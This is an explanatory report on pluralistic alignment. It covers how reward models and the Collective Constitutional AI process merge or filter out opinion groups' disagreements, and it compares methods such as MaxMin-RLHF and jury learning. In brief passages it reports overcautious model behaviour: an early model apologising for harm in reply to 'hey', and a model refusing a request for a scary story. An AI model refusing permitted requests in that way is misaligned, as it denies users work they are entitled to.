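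Part of the difference comes from the language model a developer starts with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) used identical preference data and settings to train reward models from two base models, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama. The Llama versions gave higher scores to words about individual achievement and freedom, and the Gemma versions to words about love and relationships. The base models had the same leanings before any preference training.

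With about 77,000 comparisons from one dataset, the gap narrowed early in training but then persisted. With more than 100,000 comparisons from another dataset, it mostly disappeared, but reward models built on a third base model, Qwen, still differed from the others after 100,000 comparisons. The researchers also found a large gap between two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons, although their training method may have helped preserve it.

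These results are compatible with Elle's consistent rankings, because reward models can disagree about many individual responses and still match the same groups best. But they mean that a developer who changes the base model should repeat the audit, even if the annotators and their comparisons stay the same.

### Closeness is not influence

Suppose the audit of the A, B, C reward model includes a third group, whose members rank the responses B, A, C. The reward model ranks every pair the same way, so the group gets a perfect score. But none of its members took part in the training. The model's ranking resulted from merging the conflicting preferences of two other groups.

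A reward model can also match an opinion group because of the base model it was built from. If a group values independence above community, a Llama-based reward model will probably seem closer to it than a Gemma-based one, even when the same people trained both. The response pool could also cause a match, since annotators can't choose a response they were never shown.

To find out whether a group influenced the training, someone has to compare the reward model with one trained without that group's data:

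$$\text{Influence}_g = A_g(\text{trained with } g) - A_g(\text{trained without } g)$$

In the example, training without the 40% would produce the ranking A, B, C, which agrees with them on only one of the three pairs. Their data raised their score from one-third to two-thirds, so their influence on it is one-third. Removing the 60% instead would produce B, C, A, so the 60% also have an influence of one-third on their own score. The third group has no data to remove, so its influence is zero.

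Verhoeven and colleagues use a similar comparison for individual pairs. They trained the same reward model on 25 random subsets of the data, each leaving out some of the users, and compared how well it performed on a pair when that pair was in the training data and when it wasn't. An auditor could leave out opinion groups instead, and leave out randomly chosen annotators as a control, since removing any large set of comparisons will change the scores somewhat.

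Random subsets also help when groups overlap. If two groups both prefer B to C, removing either one changes nothing because the other still supplies the preference, so leaving out one group at a time would suggest that neither had any influence. To detect their influence, some of the training runs must leave out both.

Even then, a group's effect may come from how the developer recruited its members. In Community Alignment, Verhoeven and colleagues found that the reward models did much worse on new comparisons from people with no more than a secondary education. Nearly all of those people came from a second wave of recruitment, and the researchers found no difference in their English or the topics they discussed. The models may have learned something about that wave that has little to do with education.

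### What developers would have to release

Anyone who can get scores from a reward model can measure how closely it matches a group. The other questions require more:

| What the developer releases | What an auditor could find out |
|---|---|
| The reward model, or access to its scores | Which groups' judgements it matches |
| The base model and early versions from training | Whether the match existed before the preference data had much effect |
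| Each comparison, with an arbitrary label for the annotator | Which people supplied which preferences |
| The source of each response, and all the options shown | Whether the response pool could explain the match |
| The training code and settings | What changes without a group's data |

Besides the annotators' labels, the auditor needs to know which opinion group each annotator belongs to. The simplest way to find out is for the developer to have annotators vote, before they start work, on the same statements as the public. Without those votes, the auditor would have to infer the groups from the comparisons.

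Auditors often can't even get a reward model's scores. Christian, Kirk and colleagues wrote in 2025 that no major lab had openly released a reward model, so the published audits cover models from smaller developers and academic teams, not those behind the most widely used chatbots.

Developers have a legitimate reason to withhold some of the data. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026), which reweights annotators to match the public, uses only de-identified labels because personal data in training creates privacy and misuse risks. A de-identified label may not protect someone if it links 60 of their judgements about religion, politics and family life. To avoid publishing those judgements, a developer could run the auditor's code internally and release only the results for each group, including the results of retraining without that group. The auditor would then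 need a way to verify that the developer had used the real reward model and all of its data.

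## What was left out when Polis groups guided the training of a model?

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), an organisation that works on public input into AI, used a Polis conversation to choose principles for training a chatbot. They called the method Collective Constitutional AI. Huang and colleagues later published the votes as well as the principles, so readers can trace some of the disagreements that the training left out.

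### From 1,127 statements to 75 principles

A survey company recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. Participants also had to have recently read about generative AI and discussed it with friends or family, because pilot participants who hadn't had submitted off-topic statements. The sample therefore left out Americans who had paid little attention to AI.

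The researchers supplied 21 opening statements. Participants added more, for a total of 1,127, and cast 38,252 votes. CIP's moderators removed statements that were hateful, nonsensical, duplicate, irrelevant or technically infeasible, which left 275. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that some of these decisions were debatable. For example, the moderators rejected a statement that people with criminal records should have restricted access to AI. It couldn't have served as a rule for choosing between responses, but the participant who wrote it may have cared about it.

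Polis sorted the participants into two opinion groups. The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus, which multiplies the groups' estimated rates of agreement. The scores ran from 0.04 to 0.96, with a median of 0.70. Starting with the highest score, they accepted statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in the constitution that Anthropic's staff had written for its Claude models. The effective threshold was 0.723, above the median, so they accepted fewer than half of the 275 statements.

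After merging similar statements, the researchers reworded each one as an instruction. For example, "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful." Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* lists the resulting 75 principles.

### One constitution, one model

Constitutional AI replaces some human judgements with those of a language model. For each prompt in a database, a grader model compares two responses and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices help train a single reward model, which then guides the chatbot's training.

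Merging therefore happened twice. The consensus ranking first removed statements that either group was reluctant to accept, and the reward model then combined the remaining principles with human judgements of helpfulness into one score per response. Nobody ranked the principles by importance, and Huang and colleagues left any trade-offs to the model. They did not use the opinion groups after selecting the principles.

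Some decisions that strongly affected the chatbot's behaviour were never put to the public, such as how much weight the training data put on harmlessness. The weight was too high at first, so early versions answered "hey" by apologising for previous harmful responses. The researchers reduced it until the chatbot behaved sensibly.

### What the evaluation measured

The researchers trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The Public model used the new one, and the Standard model used Anthropic's. They performed almost identically on tests of general knowledge (72.3% and 72.4%) and school mathematics (85.6% and 85.2%). Human raters found them about equally helpful. On harmlessness, the Standard model led by 22 Elo points, which is equivalent to winning about 53% of comparisons. This lead was only just statistically significant.

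The models differed most clearly in social bias. The researchers measured this with BBQ, a test that asks questions without giving enough information to answer them and checks whether the model falls back on stereotypes. The Public model was less biased on all nine dimensions, with an especially large improvement on disability. One possible reason is that the public constitution includes a principle about accessibility for people with disabilities, which Anthropic's constitution lacked.

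On OpinionQA, the collection of American survey questions that Elle later used, both models' answers were slightly closer to liberals' answers than to conservatives'. The public constitution did not measurably change that balance, but it lowered the match with every political group by two to three percentage points, probably because the Public model declined to give an opinion more often.

None of these tests compared the models with the two opinion groups, so the published results might have looked the same even if the Public model had sided with one group in every dispute between the two. The researchers also had no direct measure of whether the model followed its constitution.

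### The conflict that the filter removed

Huang and colleagues give two examples of conflicting statements they dropped because neither had the support of both groups. One put the common good ahead of individual preferences or rights. The other put "personal responsibility and individual liberty over collective welfare". Both were among the researchers' own opening statements, so the conflict appeared in the data partly because they had asked about it.

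The constitution kept the underlying values in a weaker form. One principle favours the response that most "encourages the common good between humans", and another favours the one that most "respects human autonomy", but the constitution gives no guidance on which should take priority when they conflict. For example, a user might ask for help opposing a wind farm next to his house. Simply helping him respects his autonomy, but also explaining the benefits of wind power may do more for the common good. The researchers knew that the groups disagreed about this kind of trade-off, but they trained the Public model without either group's view of it.

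Other contested subjects are also missing from the final constitution. The researchers had marked eight of their 21 opening statements as potentially controversial. Only one of the eight, about conspiracy theories, has a clear counterpart in the constitution, compared with most of the other 13. Besides the two statements above, the missing ones concern marginalised communities, historical injustices, free speech, non-Western perspectives and support for democracy. Some of these may have been left out because neither group liked them much.

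Even if the researchers had kept the contested statements, those statements might have had little effect on the model. The researchers trained both models on the same database of prompts, and later called this "likely a mistake" because some of the public's principles may have been irrelevant to those prompts. For example, a principle about liberty and collective welfare has little effect if no prompt raises the issue.

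Huang and colleagues concluded that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. They measured polarisation as one minus the difference between the shares agreeing and disagreeing, and the median was 0.25. If nobody passes, that is a split of 87.5% to 12.5%. But the median gives a statement against bullying the same weight as one about individual rights, so a few deep disputes hardly affect it. Broad agreement is also normal on Polis. In the conversations that Gelauff studied, about 82% of statements drew more agreement than disagreement.

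People who agree on a principle may still disagree about how to apply it. The public constitution favours the response that is "least scary". When asked for a scary story about death, the Public model refused, while the Standard model wrote one. Participants who wanted chatbots not to be scary may not have been thinking of people who ask for ghost stories. The researchers suggest showing future participants examples of a model's behaviour.

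The available evidence doesn't show that statements win consensus by being vague. In *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026) had language models play people with different views and judge which actions each statement would allow. The more these judgements differed, the more ambiguous the statement. In four other Polis datasets, ambiguous statements did not win more support across the two groups. The method is rough, since its scores correlated only moderately (0.48) with those from real people in a separate test. A statement can also be vague but win for other reasons. One example is the principle that favours the response with "the most good qualities".

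### How the clustering affects what gets in

Consensus scores fall as the number of groups rises, so a fixed threshold becomes harder to reach.

| Number of groups | Score if 90% of every group agrees | Agreement needed in every group to reach 0.723 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.81 | 85.0% |
| 3 | 0.729 | 89.8% |
| 4 | 0.656 | 92.2% |
| 5 | 0.590 | 93.7% |

With the threshold fixed at 0.723, adding a fourth group would exclude a statement that 90% of every group supports. This is a realistic concern because Gelauff's recalculations changed the number of groups in 42 of 112 conversations.

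In this experiment, however, the threshold was not fixed in advance. If Polis had found four groups, the researchers would still have collected 95 ideas, and the threshold would probably have fallen. The clustering mattered because it affected the order of the statements. For example, if 95% of group A and 80% of group B agree with one statement, it scores 0.76. If 85% and 88% agree with another, it scores 0.75. Splitting group B into two halves with identical opinions counts those opinions twice, so the scores become 0.61 and 0.66 and the order reverses, even though no one has changed a vote.

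Since group size doesn't affect the consensus score, a small minority can keep a statement out, but only if k-means puts them in their own group. If 100 of the participants had formed their own group, only about 14 of them would have voted on an average statement. Four passes or disagreements among those 14 would have put the statement below 0.723, even if everyone else agreed with it. If k-means had instead placed the same 100 people in a group of 500, a statement they all opposed could still have scored about 0.78.

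*Community by Design* (2025) calls the score "largely ad hoc" and describes an alternative that weights groups by the square root of their size. Groups of 900 and 100 people would then have 75% and 25% of the weight instead of half each.

### The researchers' reasons and the alternatives

Huang and colleagues chose group-aware consensus to protect minorities from the majority, and because a numerical rule left less room for their own judgement. They made their constitution the same length as Anthropic's because they did not know how well training would work with a much longer one. They merged duplicates so that an idea wouldn't gain weight because several people had submitted it without seeing each other's statements. For example, they reduced ten statements about objectivity and bias to four. Keeping the duplicates might have reflected majority opinion better, and the researchers were unsure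 whether merging them was the right choice.

They also considered keeping every statement and training more often on those with higher consensus scores. That would have included both statements about liberty and the common good, but the reward model would then have averaged their opposing requirements.

A different approach is to give each group a share of the principles. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes*, name the experiment as a possible use for such methods. In their example, 100 voters choose ten winners from 27 candidates:

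| | 10 candidates | 7 candidates | 10 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 voters | Neutral | Approve | Approve |
| 40 voters | Approve | Disapprove | Neutral |

Ranking candidates by approvals minus disapprovals elects the last ten, so the 40 voters get nobody they approve of. A proportional method could give them four of the ten places, or fewer if blocking candidates they dislike counts as part of their share. Group-aware consensus does worse than either. It counts a pass the same as a disagreement, so if neutral voters pass, the last 17 candidates all get the same score, whether the minority opposes them or would tolerate them.

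Proportional selection would represent more of the public's views, but it could also give a single model contradictory instructions.

### What the public votes could still show

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) argues that a written constitution is easier for the public to understand and debate than the choices of crowdworkers. That is true of the principles it contains, but readers can't tell from the 75 principles alone what the groups disagreed about. The votes can show this, but no published study appears to have reanalysed them to find out.

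An auditor could regroup the participants using different clustering methods and numbers of groups, then list the principles that enter or leave the constitution. Resampling the votes would show which selections could easily have gone the other way. If the two groups were the same size, each would have cast at most about 70 votes on an average statement. If 85% of each group truly agreed, the estimated score would have a standard error of about 0.05. The median statement scored only 0.023 below the threshold, so chance probably decided some of the selections.

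Huang and colleagues did not analyse the passes, so the auditor could also separate statements that one group opposed from those it was unsure about. The auditor could also check whether the people who supported the common-good statement were the same ones who rejected the liberty statement. If many people agreed with both, the conflict may lie within individuals as much as between groups.

The votes can't show which group the trained model favours. To find that out, an auditor would need access to the model, prompts based on the dropped statements, and people who had voted on the same statements to judge its responses.

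### Later public-input exercises

CIP called the experiment a success and hoped that communities would use similar methods to train models for their own needs. OpenAI also funded experiments in public input through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme. *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale* (2024) describes one of them, Recursive Public, whose organisers worried that too much emphasis on consensus would hide the range of opinion. They used language models to group statements by theme instead of selecting the most popular ones. This produced a map of the debate, which is useful for starting a negotiation but harder to turn into training instructions.

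For its later CoVal dataset, OpenAI asked people to rank actual responses, so the dataset depends less on agreement about abstract principles. Still, *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) finds that developers do not seem to have meaningfully adopted democratic methods.

In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose keeping lasting disagreements in the constitution by marking each provision as settled, contested or underdetermined. The statements about liberty and the common good could then appear together as one contested provision. Developers would still have to decide how a model should respond when a user's request depends on that provision.

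## What does merging hide from each kind of pluralistic alignment?

In the constitution experiment, the researchers filtered out much of the disagreement before training, and the reward model merged the rest. How much this matters depends on the kind of pluralism a developer wants. A chatbot that lists the reasonable answers needs different information from one that adopts a perspective on request or matches a population's answers. Opinion groups restore some of this information better than they restore the rest of it.

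### Considered views that score like mistakes

An Overton-pluralistic chatbot has to recognise when an unpopular answer is some group's considered view. Suppose annotators compare a neutral reply to a grieving user with two alternatives. A religious reply wins 15% of the time because 15% of people sincerely prefer it. A muddled reply also wins 15% of the time, but because hurried annotators pick it by mistake. Both score 1.73 points below the neutral reply, so a developer who has only the scores can't tell which of the two the chatbot should include among its answers.

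Opinion groups could help distinguish shared values from mistakes. If the people who chose a religious reply also voted alike on statements about faith, then a group with shared views supports that reply. Mistakes should be scattered across the groups. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses a similar method in its benchmark, OP-Bench. For each of 60 questions, the benchmark sorts users into clusters by opinion, and a judge rates how well the chatbot's response represents each user. The response covers a cluster if the average rating for its members reaches a threshold.

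Group support shows that people hold a view, but not that the view is reasonable. A large group may be wrong about whether a medicine works, so someone still has to decide whether its answer belongs on the list. A developer can't avoid this problem by aiming for neutrality either. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites research in which models that covered more viewpoints tended to score lower on political neutrality.

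### Rankings that a single score can't reproduce

A steerable chatbot needs the ranking that someone with a given perspective would give the responses. In the earlier example, 60% of annotators rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A, while the reward model ranks them B, A, C. A user who asks for either group's perspective should get that group's ranking, but the reward model's scores contain only the merged one. Optimising harder or more gently against those scores doesn't change the order.

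Brodkey and colleagues give a simple example of how much value merging can lose. Two equally common types of user prefer different responses, and each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any fixed mixture of the two responses gives people an average value of 0.5. A chatbot with access to each user's type can give everyone a value of 1.

If members of each opinion group also judged responses, their judgments would supply the missing rankings. A new user could vote on a few of the original statements, and the chatbot could then use the ranking from the group that voted most like them. But the user may agree with that group on most statements and still want a different kind of reply. Asking users which perspective they want is safer, but the groups would then need descriptions that people outside the original consultation can understand.

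### Shares that disappear with three or more answers

A distributional chatbot needs the share of people who want each answer. With two responses, a Bradley–Terry score preserves these shares. For example, a lead of 0.85 points corresponds to 70% support. With more responses, the score usually doesn't preserve them. In the example with Christian, Muslim, secular and neutral replies, a third of people want each of the first three, and everyone ranks the neutral reply second. If a chatbot starts by giving all four equally often, gentle training (*k* = 1) makes it give the neutral reply 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. Matching people's first choices would mean never giving the neutral reply.

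The original comparisons limit what share of people could favour each reply, but don't determine it. Anyone whose favourite is the neutral reply will choose it over every alternative, so the share of such people can't exceed the reply's lowest win rate, which is two-thirds. The true share here is zero, but the win rates would be the same if two-thirds of people liked the neutral reply best, the remaining third liked it least, and preferences among the other replies were evenly divided. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses pairwise comparisons to work out which population shares are possible, then trains a chatbot to respond in proportion to them.

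Opinion groups help less here. Their sizes depend on who took part and how many clusters the algorithm was set to find, and a group's size isn't the share of people who want a particular answer. A developer would do better to ask a representative sample to choose among the actual responses. Groups are still useful for checking the result. Wu and Bodhwani describe two equally large groups, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second choose a certain option. A model that predicts 20% for the first and 80% for the second matches the overall share of 50% but is off by 60 percentage points for each group.

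### Keeping one reward model

Some developers will decide that recovering the lost information isn't worth the trouble. A single reward model is simple, and because it follows Borda count, it often favours responses that many people find acceptable. It also preserves what people have in common. Lin and Brown (2026) prove in *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* that if everyone puts avoiding unsafe behaviour ahead of their other goals, a reward model trained on unlimited pooled comparisons will score every safe course of action above every unsafe one. This held in their simulations of moving robots, even when the majority supplied ten times as much data as the others.

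The same simulations showed the cost. The reward model also gave too much credit to the majority's own goals, such as moving slowly rather than fast. Lin and Brown prove that it will reproduce one group's entire ranking if that group's share of the data exceeds

$$\frac{n-1}{n+m}$$

where *n* is the number of options and *m* is the smallest number of options that the group ranks between any two on which people disagree. In the example with A, B and C, *n* is 3 and *m* is 0 for the larger camp, so the threshold is two-thirds. Above it, the minority's data still affect the sizes of the scores but no longer affect their order.

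Two experiments by Brodkey and colleagues suggest when a single compromise works well. In the coffee experiment described earlier, a distortion of 1 would match a group's best fixed choice. Nash learning gave the worst-served group a distortion of 1.28, while choosing coffees at random gave 1.12. Learning from the whole population raised average satisfaction but left several groups worse off than random choice would have.

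For six answers to why the sky is blue, Nash learning scored 1.36, and random choice did much worse, at 1.74. Two of the six answers were factually wrong, and hardly any of the simulated raters liked them best. Merging therefore seems to help most when nearly everyone rejects the bad answers, and less when people disagree about taste or values.

How a developer merges the judgements also matters. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) compared five ways of handling conflicting ratings during training. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority vote by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous examples by 0.039. A developer who wants a single reward model should at least not discard the minority's ratings before training it.

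Developers can also adjust the training without identifying any groups. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) modifies direct preference optimization so that the strength of a preference can vary between comparisons. On the PRISM dataset, this improved the average result across subgroups and left the overall average about the same. With standard training, results tended to be worse than average for education groups that had supplied few comparisons, but this was hard to see in the overall average because those groups had so little weight in it.

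### Protecting the worst-off group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, train a separate reward model for each group and then train one chatbot to satisfy the group that is doing worst. The algorithm starts with a fixed number of reward models. It assigns each annotator to the model that best predicts their choices, retrains each model on its own annotators, and repeats. The chatbot's training then aims for

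$$\max_\pi \; \min_u \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[r_u(x,y)\right]$$

where π is the chatbot's way of responding and $r_u$ is the reward model for group *u*, with the usual penalty for straying from the original model. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest average reward and adjusts the chatbot in that group's favour.

To show why this might be necessary, the researchers trained single reward models on two groups in different proportions. GPT-4 played the annotators.

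| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Once the majority was twice as large, the reward model predicted the minority's choices worse than a coin flip would.

The new method sorted all the simulated users correctly after four rounds. GPT-4 judged that the resulting chatbot beat the original model in 57.5% of comparisons for the first group and 60% for the second. With a single reward model and ten times as many users from the first group as from the second, the win rates were 55.1% and 45.1%. That comparison overstates the new method's advantage, because its training data had equal numbers from each group. A single reward model trained on an even mix gave win rates of 56% and 52%, so the fairer estimate of the gain for the second group is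 8 points.

A more basic problem with comparing groups' rewards is that adding ten points to all of a group's scores can change which group appears worst off, even though it leaves that group's preferences unchanged. Suppose each camp in the A, B, C example values its first choice at 2, its second at 1 and its last at 0. Ignoring the penalty, the fairest chatbot under the max–min rule gives B two-thirds of the time and A one-third, for an average value of 4/3 to each camp. Adding ten points to all the larger camp's scores makes the smaller camp always look worse off, so the chatbot always gives B. Adding them to the smaller camp's scores instead makes it always give A.

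A developer therefore has to choose a common zero point. Wojtowicz and colleagues use the welfare each person would get from random choices. Maximising average welfare subject to their minimum for everyone has the same effect as giving extra weight to certain people:

$$\sum_n (w_n + \eta_n)\,U_n$$

Here $U_n$ is person *n*'s welfare, $w_n$ is their ordinary weight, and $\eta_n$ is positive only if the minimum keeps their welfare from falling further. In the Community Alignment data, most of the welfare lost by imposing the minimum came from protecting a few people with unusual preferences, which left everyone else much worse off. A lower minimum reduces this loss, whereas a strict max–min rule lets the worst-off person determine the outcome.

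### Several reward models in the right proportions

Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, try to represent disagreement without sorting people into groups at all. They train a small set of reward models, each with a weight, and require the models to disagree about as often as people do. For any two responses, the predicted share of people who prefer the first is

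$$\hat{p} = \sum_{j=1}^{k} \alpha_j \,\mathbf{1}\left[r_j(y_1) > r_j(y_2)\right]$$

where $\alpha_j$ is the weight of reward model *j* and the bracket counts as 1 if that model prefers $y_1$. If 70% of people prefer $y_1$, models with about 70% of the weight should prefer it too.

The first reward model learns from the share of annotators who chose each response. The next one learns from the remaining errors, and the procedure then recalculates all the weights. The training data must include several judgements of each pair but need not record who made them.

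On four datasets, two to four reward models usually matched people's vote shares better than any single model could, but the researchers assumed that a single model predicts a unanimous choice for every pair. That assumption gives a squared error of 0.09 when people split 70% to 30%. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model can predict 70%, so the comparison doesn't show that several reward models predict vote shares better than one. The main advantage of several models is that each has a consistent ranking that can be used to train a separate chatbot.

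Those chatbots could serve all three kinds of pluralism. A developer could show users a response from each, let users pick the chatbot that suits them, or draw one at random according to the weights. But Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models need not correspond to real groups. Suppose, as before, that half the people rank three responses A, B, C and the other half rank them C, B, A. Two reward models that rank them B, A, C and C, A, B would match every pairwise share exactly. A chatbot that drew on these models at random would give B half the time, although B is nobody's first choice, and would never give A, which half the people like best.

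### Juries of simulated people

Another approach keeps a model of each person and has the models vote on what the chatbot should say. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) describes an early version called jury learning, which models every annotator and lets the developer decide how much weight each demographic group gets. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, each juror is a personal reward model built from a few shared reward functions, as in LoRe. A language model proposes several responses, the jurors rank them, and a voting rule picks the winner. The developer can see how each juror voted and which jurors were outvoted.

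The choice of voting rule can determine which group's preferred response wins. The paper tested juries of 30 simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries on questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules usually picked the same response. When the jury had equal numbers from each century, the rules picked different responses on two of the three questions.

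On gender equality and marriage, Borda count usually picked the response that the 20th-century jury had chosen on its own. Instant-runoff voting, which repeatedly eliminates the response with the fewest first choices, picked the 16th-century jury's response most often, though on marriage it did so for only 41% of the juries drawn. This is probably because the 16th-century jurors agreed with one another much more, so they concentrated their first choices on fewer responses. These are toy results, since the researcher made up the jurors' values, but real groups also differ in how united they are.

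A jury still produces only one answer. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods designed for diversity stop being pluralistic if they finally reduce several acceptable alternatives to a single target. The warning also applies to max–min training. Both methods may choose a fairer answer than ordinary training does, but neither gives users the range of views or an answer from their own perspective.

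### Minorities inside groups

Averaging within a group can also hide some of its members' views. Suppose an opinion group contains half the population, and a minority within it makes up 5% of the population. That minority is a tenth of the group, so if they alone oppose a response, the group still supports it by nine to one. Max–min training could give that group the highest priority and still not help the minority, because the group's reward model mostly reflects the other nine-tenths. OP-Bench has the same weakness, since a cluster's average rating can pass the threshold when a tenth of its members feel unrepresented. Wu and Bodhwani found no eligible study that tested Overton pluralism separately within countries or demographic subgroups.

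The 5% minority does no better without groups. If the other 95% share one ranking, the minority can't change how a single reward model orders any list of up to 19 responses. A jury of 30 people drawn at random has a 21% chance of including none of them.

Calibrated reward models can leave them out too. If a separate reward model represents them and the developer deletes it, the predicted shares change by at most five percentage points, which adds no more than 0.0025 to the squared error of an otherwise perfect set. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues prove that a developer can remove the reward models that disagree most with the population without making the predicted shares much less accurate. Those models might endorse behaviour that most people would strongly reject. But the measure of disagreement ignores what each disagreement is about, so a developer who relied on it could remove the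 reward model of a harmless religious minority along with that of a group that wants dangerous advice.

Smaller groups help only if there is enough data. Brodkey and colleagues allow groups to overlap, so a developer can list both a large group and a minority inside it and get a guarantee for each. Adding groups to the list has little downside, but each group's margin of error shrinks with the square root of the number of its members in the data. A group of 5% has a margin of error about three times that of a group of 50%. The developer also has to know that the minority exists, and clustering sparse votes is least reliable for small groups. Setting a minimum for each individual removes the need to find groups, but requires a good estimate of every person's preferences.

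### People whom the groups don't fit

Fixed groups can also misdescribe people. MaxMin-RLHF puts every annotator in exactly one group, even those who fit none. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues object that such methods rely on each group's preferences staying the same across contexts, whereas people's preferences shift with the situation. They add that people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply. Someone might share a group's views on religion but reject its views on medical advice, and a chatbot that steers by group would apply both.

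A chatbot that treats people as members of a group might also make those members more alike. If it mostly shows each group the responses that group already likes, members will see fewer reasons to change their minds, and their later feedback will make the groups look more distinct than they were. No study cited here has tested this for opinion groups. Halpern, Micha and colleagues raise the closest concern in the literature, that personalisation could narrow what users read and reinforce their existing views. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues give a similar reason for using only a few reward models instead of one per person.

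A developer can reduce the risk by using opinion groups to audit a chatbot without building them into it, or by letting users choose a perspective for one conversation without storing that choice. If the chatbot depends on groups, the developer can recompute them regularly and leave some people unassigned. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* proposes a jury that keeps adding new members and dropping the oldest, so it can follow changes in a population's values.

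### Does fairness concern persons or groups?

These methods rest on different ideas about who can be treated unfairly. Wojtowicz and colleagues start from individuals, and on their view a group matters only because its members do. They cite a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, which shows that if a society's preferences follow the standard rules for rational choice under risk, and the society is indifferent between two options whenever every member is, then its preferences must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

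Chakraborty and colleagues also begin with individuals. They appeal to an egalitarian principle, discussed by the economist Amartya Sen, that society should make its worst-off individual as well off as possible. But their algorithm protects the worst-off group, and the worst-off individual may belong to a different group with a higher average. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (2026) instead focuses directly on groups. It argues that a fair procedure must not define the training objective in a way that systematically disadvantages any preference group.

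Even if only individuals matter morally, grouping people is useful because a developer can rarely estimate one person's preferences well, and people who share a complaint can argue their case together. But groups chosen for these reasons are tools for finding unfairness, and satisfying each group on average doesn't prove that every member was treated fairly.

### Does a permanent minority have a complaint?

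Suppose a chatbot has to settle 100 disputed questions, and 70% of people get their way on each. If a different 30% lose each time, everyone might get their way on about 70 questions. If the same 30% always lose, they never get their way and everyone else always does. Average satisfaction is 70% in both cases, so someone who cares only about the average has no reason to prefer either.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues contrast this with more egalitarian standards. In their example, one response is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities, is higher for the first response. They also explain that one anonymous comparison per person isn't enough to apply such a standard, but two per person can be, under certain assumptions about the structure of preferences. Finding out whether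 anyone is always on the losing side also requires data that link each person's judgements.

A defender of the average could argue that every vote counted equally and that losing often isn't an injustice in itself. This argument is strongest when the stakes are low or everyone has to live with the same decision, as with a law. It is weaker for a chatbot, which can often give different people different answers. If the 30% want religious replies to their own questions about grief, giving them those replies barely affects the majority. A common standard is easier to justify for answers that affect other people, such as advice on how to treat a neighbour.

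The chatbot could also let the groups take turns by following a randomly chosen person on each question. The minority would then win 30% of the time, and average satisfaction would fall from 70% to 58% because the majority would no longer always win. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that such lotteries can do very badly on average when a small group cares intensely and the majority barely cares, because the small group rarely gets a turn. Ordinary reward training gives the minority similar odds unless the developer optimises hard.

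### Does every group's values deserve weight?

In the jury experiment, the simulated 16th-century jurors often won instant-runoff votes on gender equality and marriage, even though the procedure was working as intended. Anyone who finds the result unacceptable believes that some values should carry less weight than others, or that no vote should decide certain questions.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel argues that the task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse despite their moral disagreements, rather than to identify the one true morality. He considers three ways of finding such principles. People with different beliefs might already agree on some of them, perhaps including human rights. They might ask what principles they would choose if they didn't know their own place in society. Or they might combine their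 views through voting and other methods from social choice theory.

These approaches would treat opinion groups differently. If human rights set the limits, a group that wants a chatbot to help persecute its neighbours gets no share of the responses, however large it is. People who didn't know which group they would belong to would probably want every group guaranteed a minimum share, in case theirs turned out to be small. A voting procedure can give every group a say, but someone must first decide who votes and which options are on the ballot.

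Developers can't avoid these decisions by training a single reward model. Wojtowicz and colleagues point out that ordinary RLHF already weights people differently, depending on who joins the annotator pool and how much each person labels.
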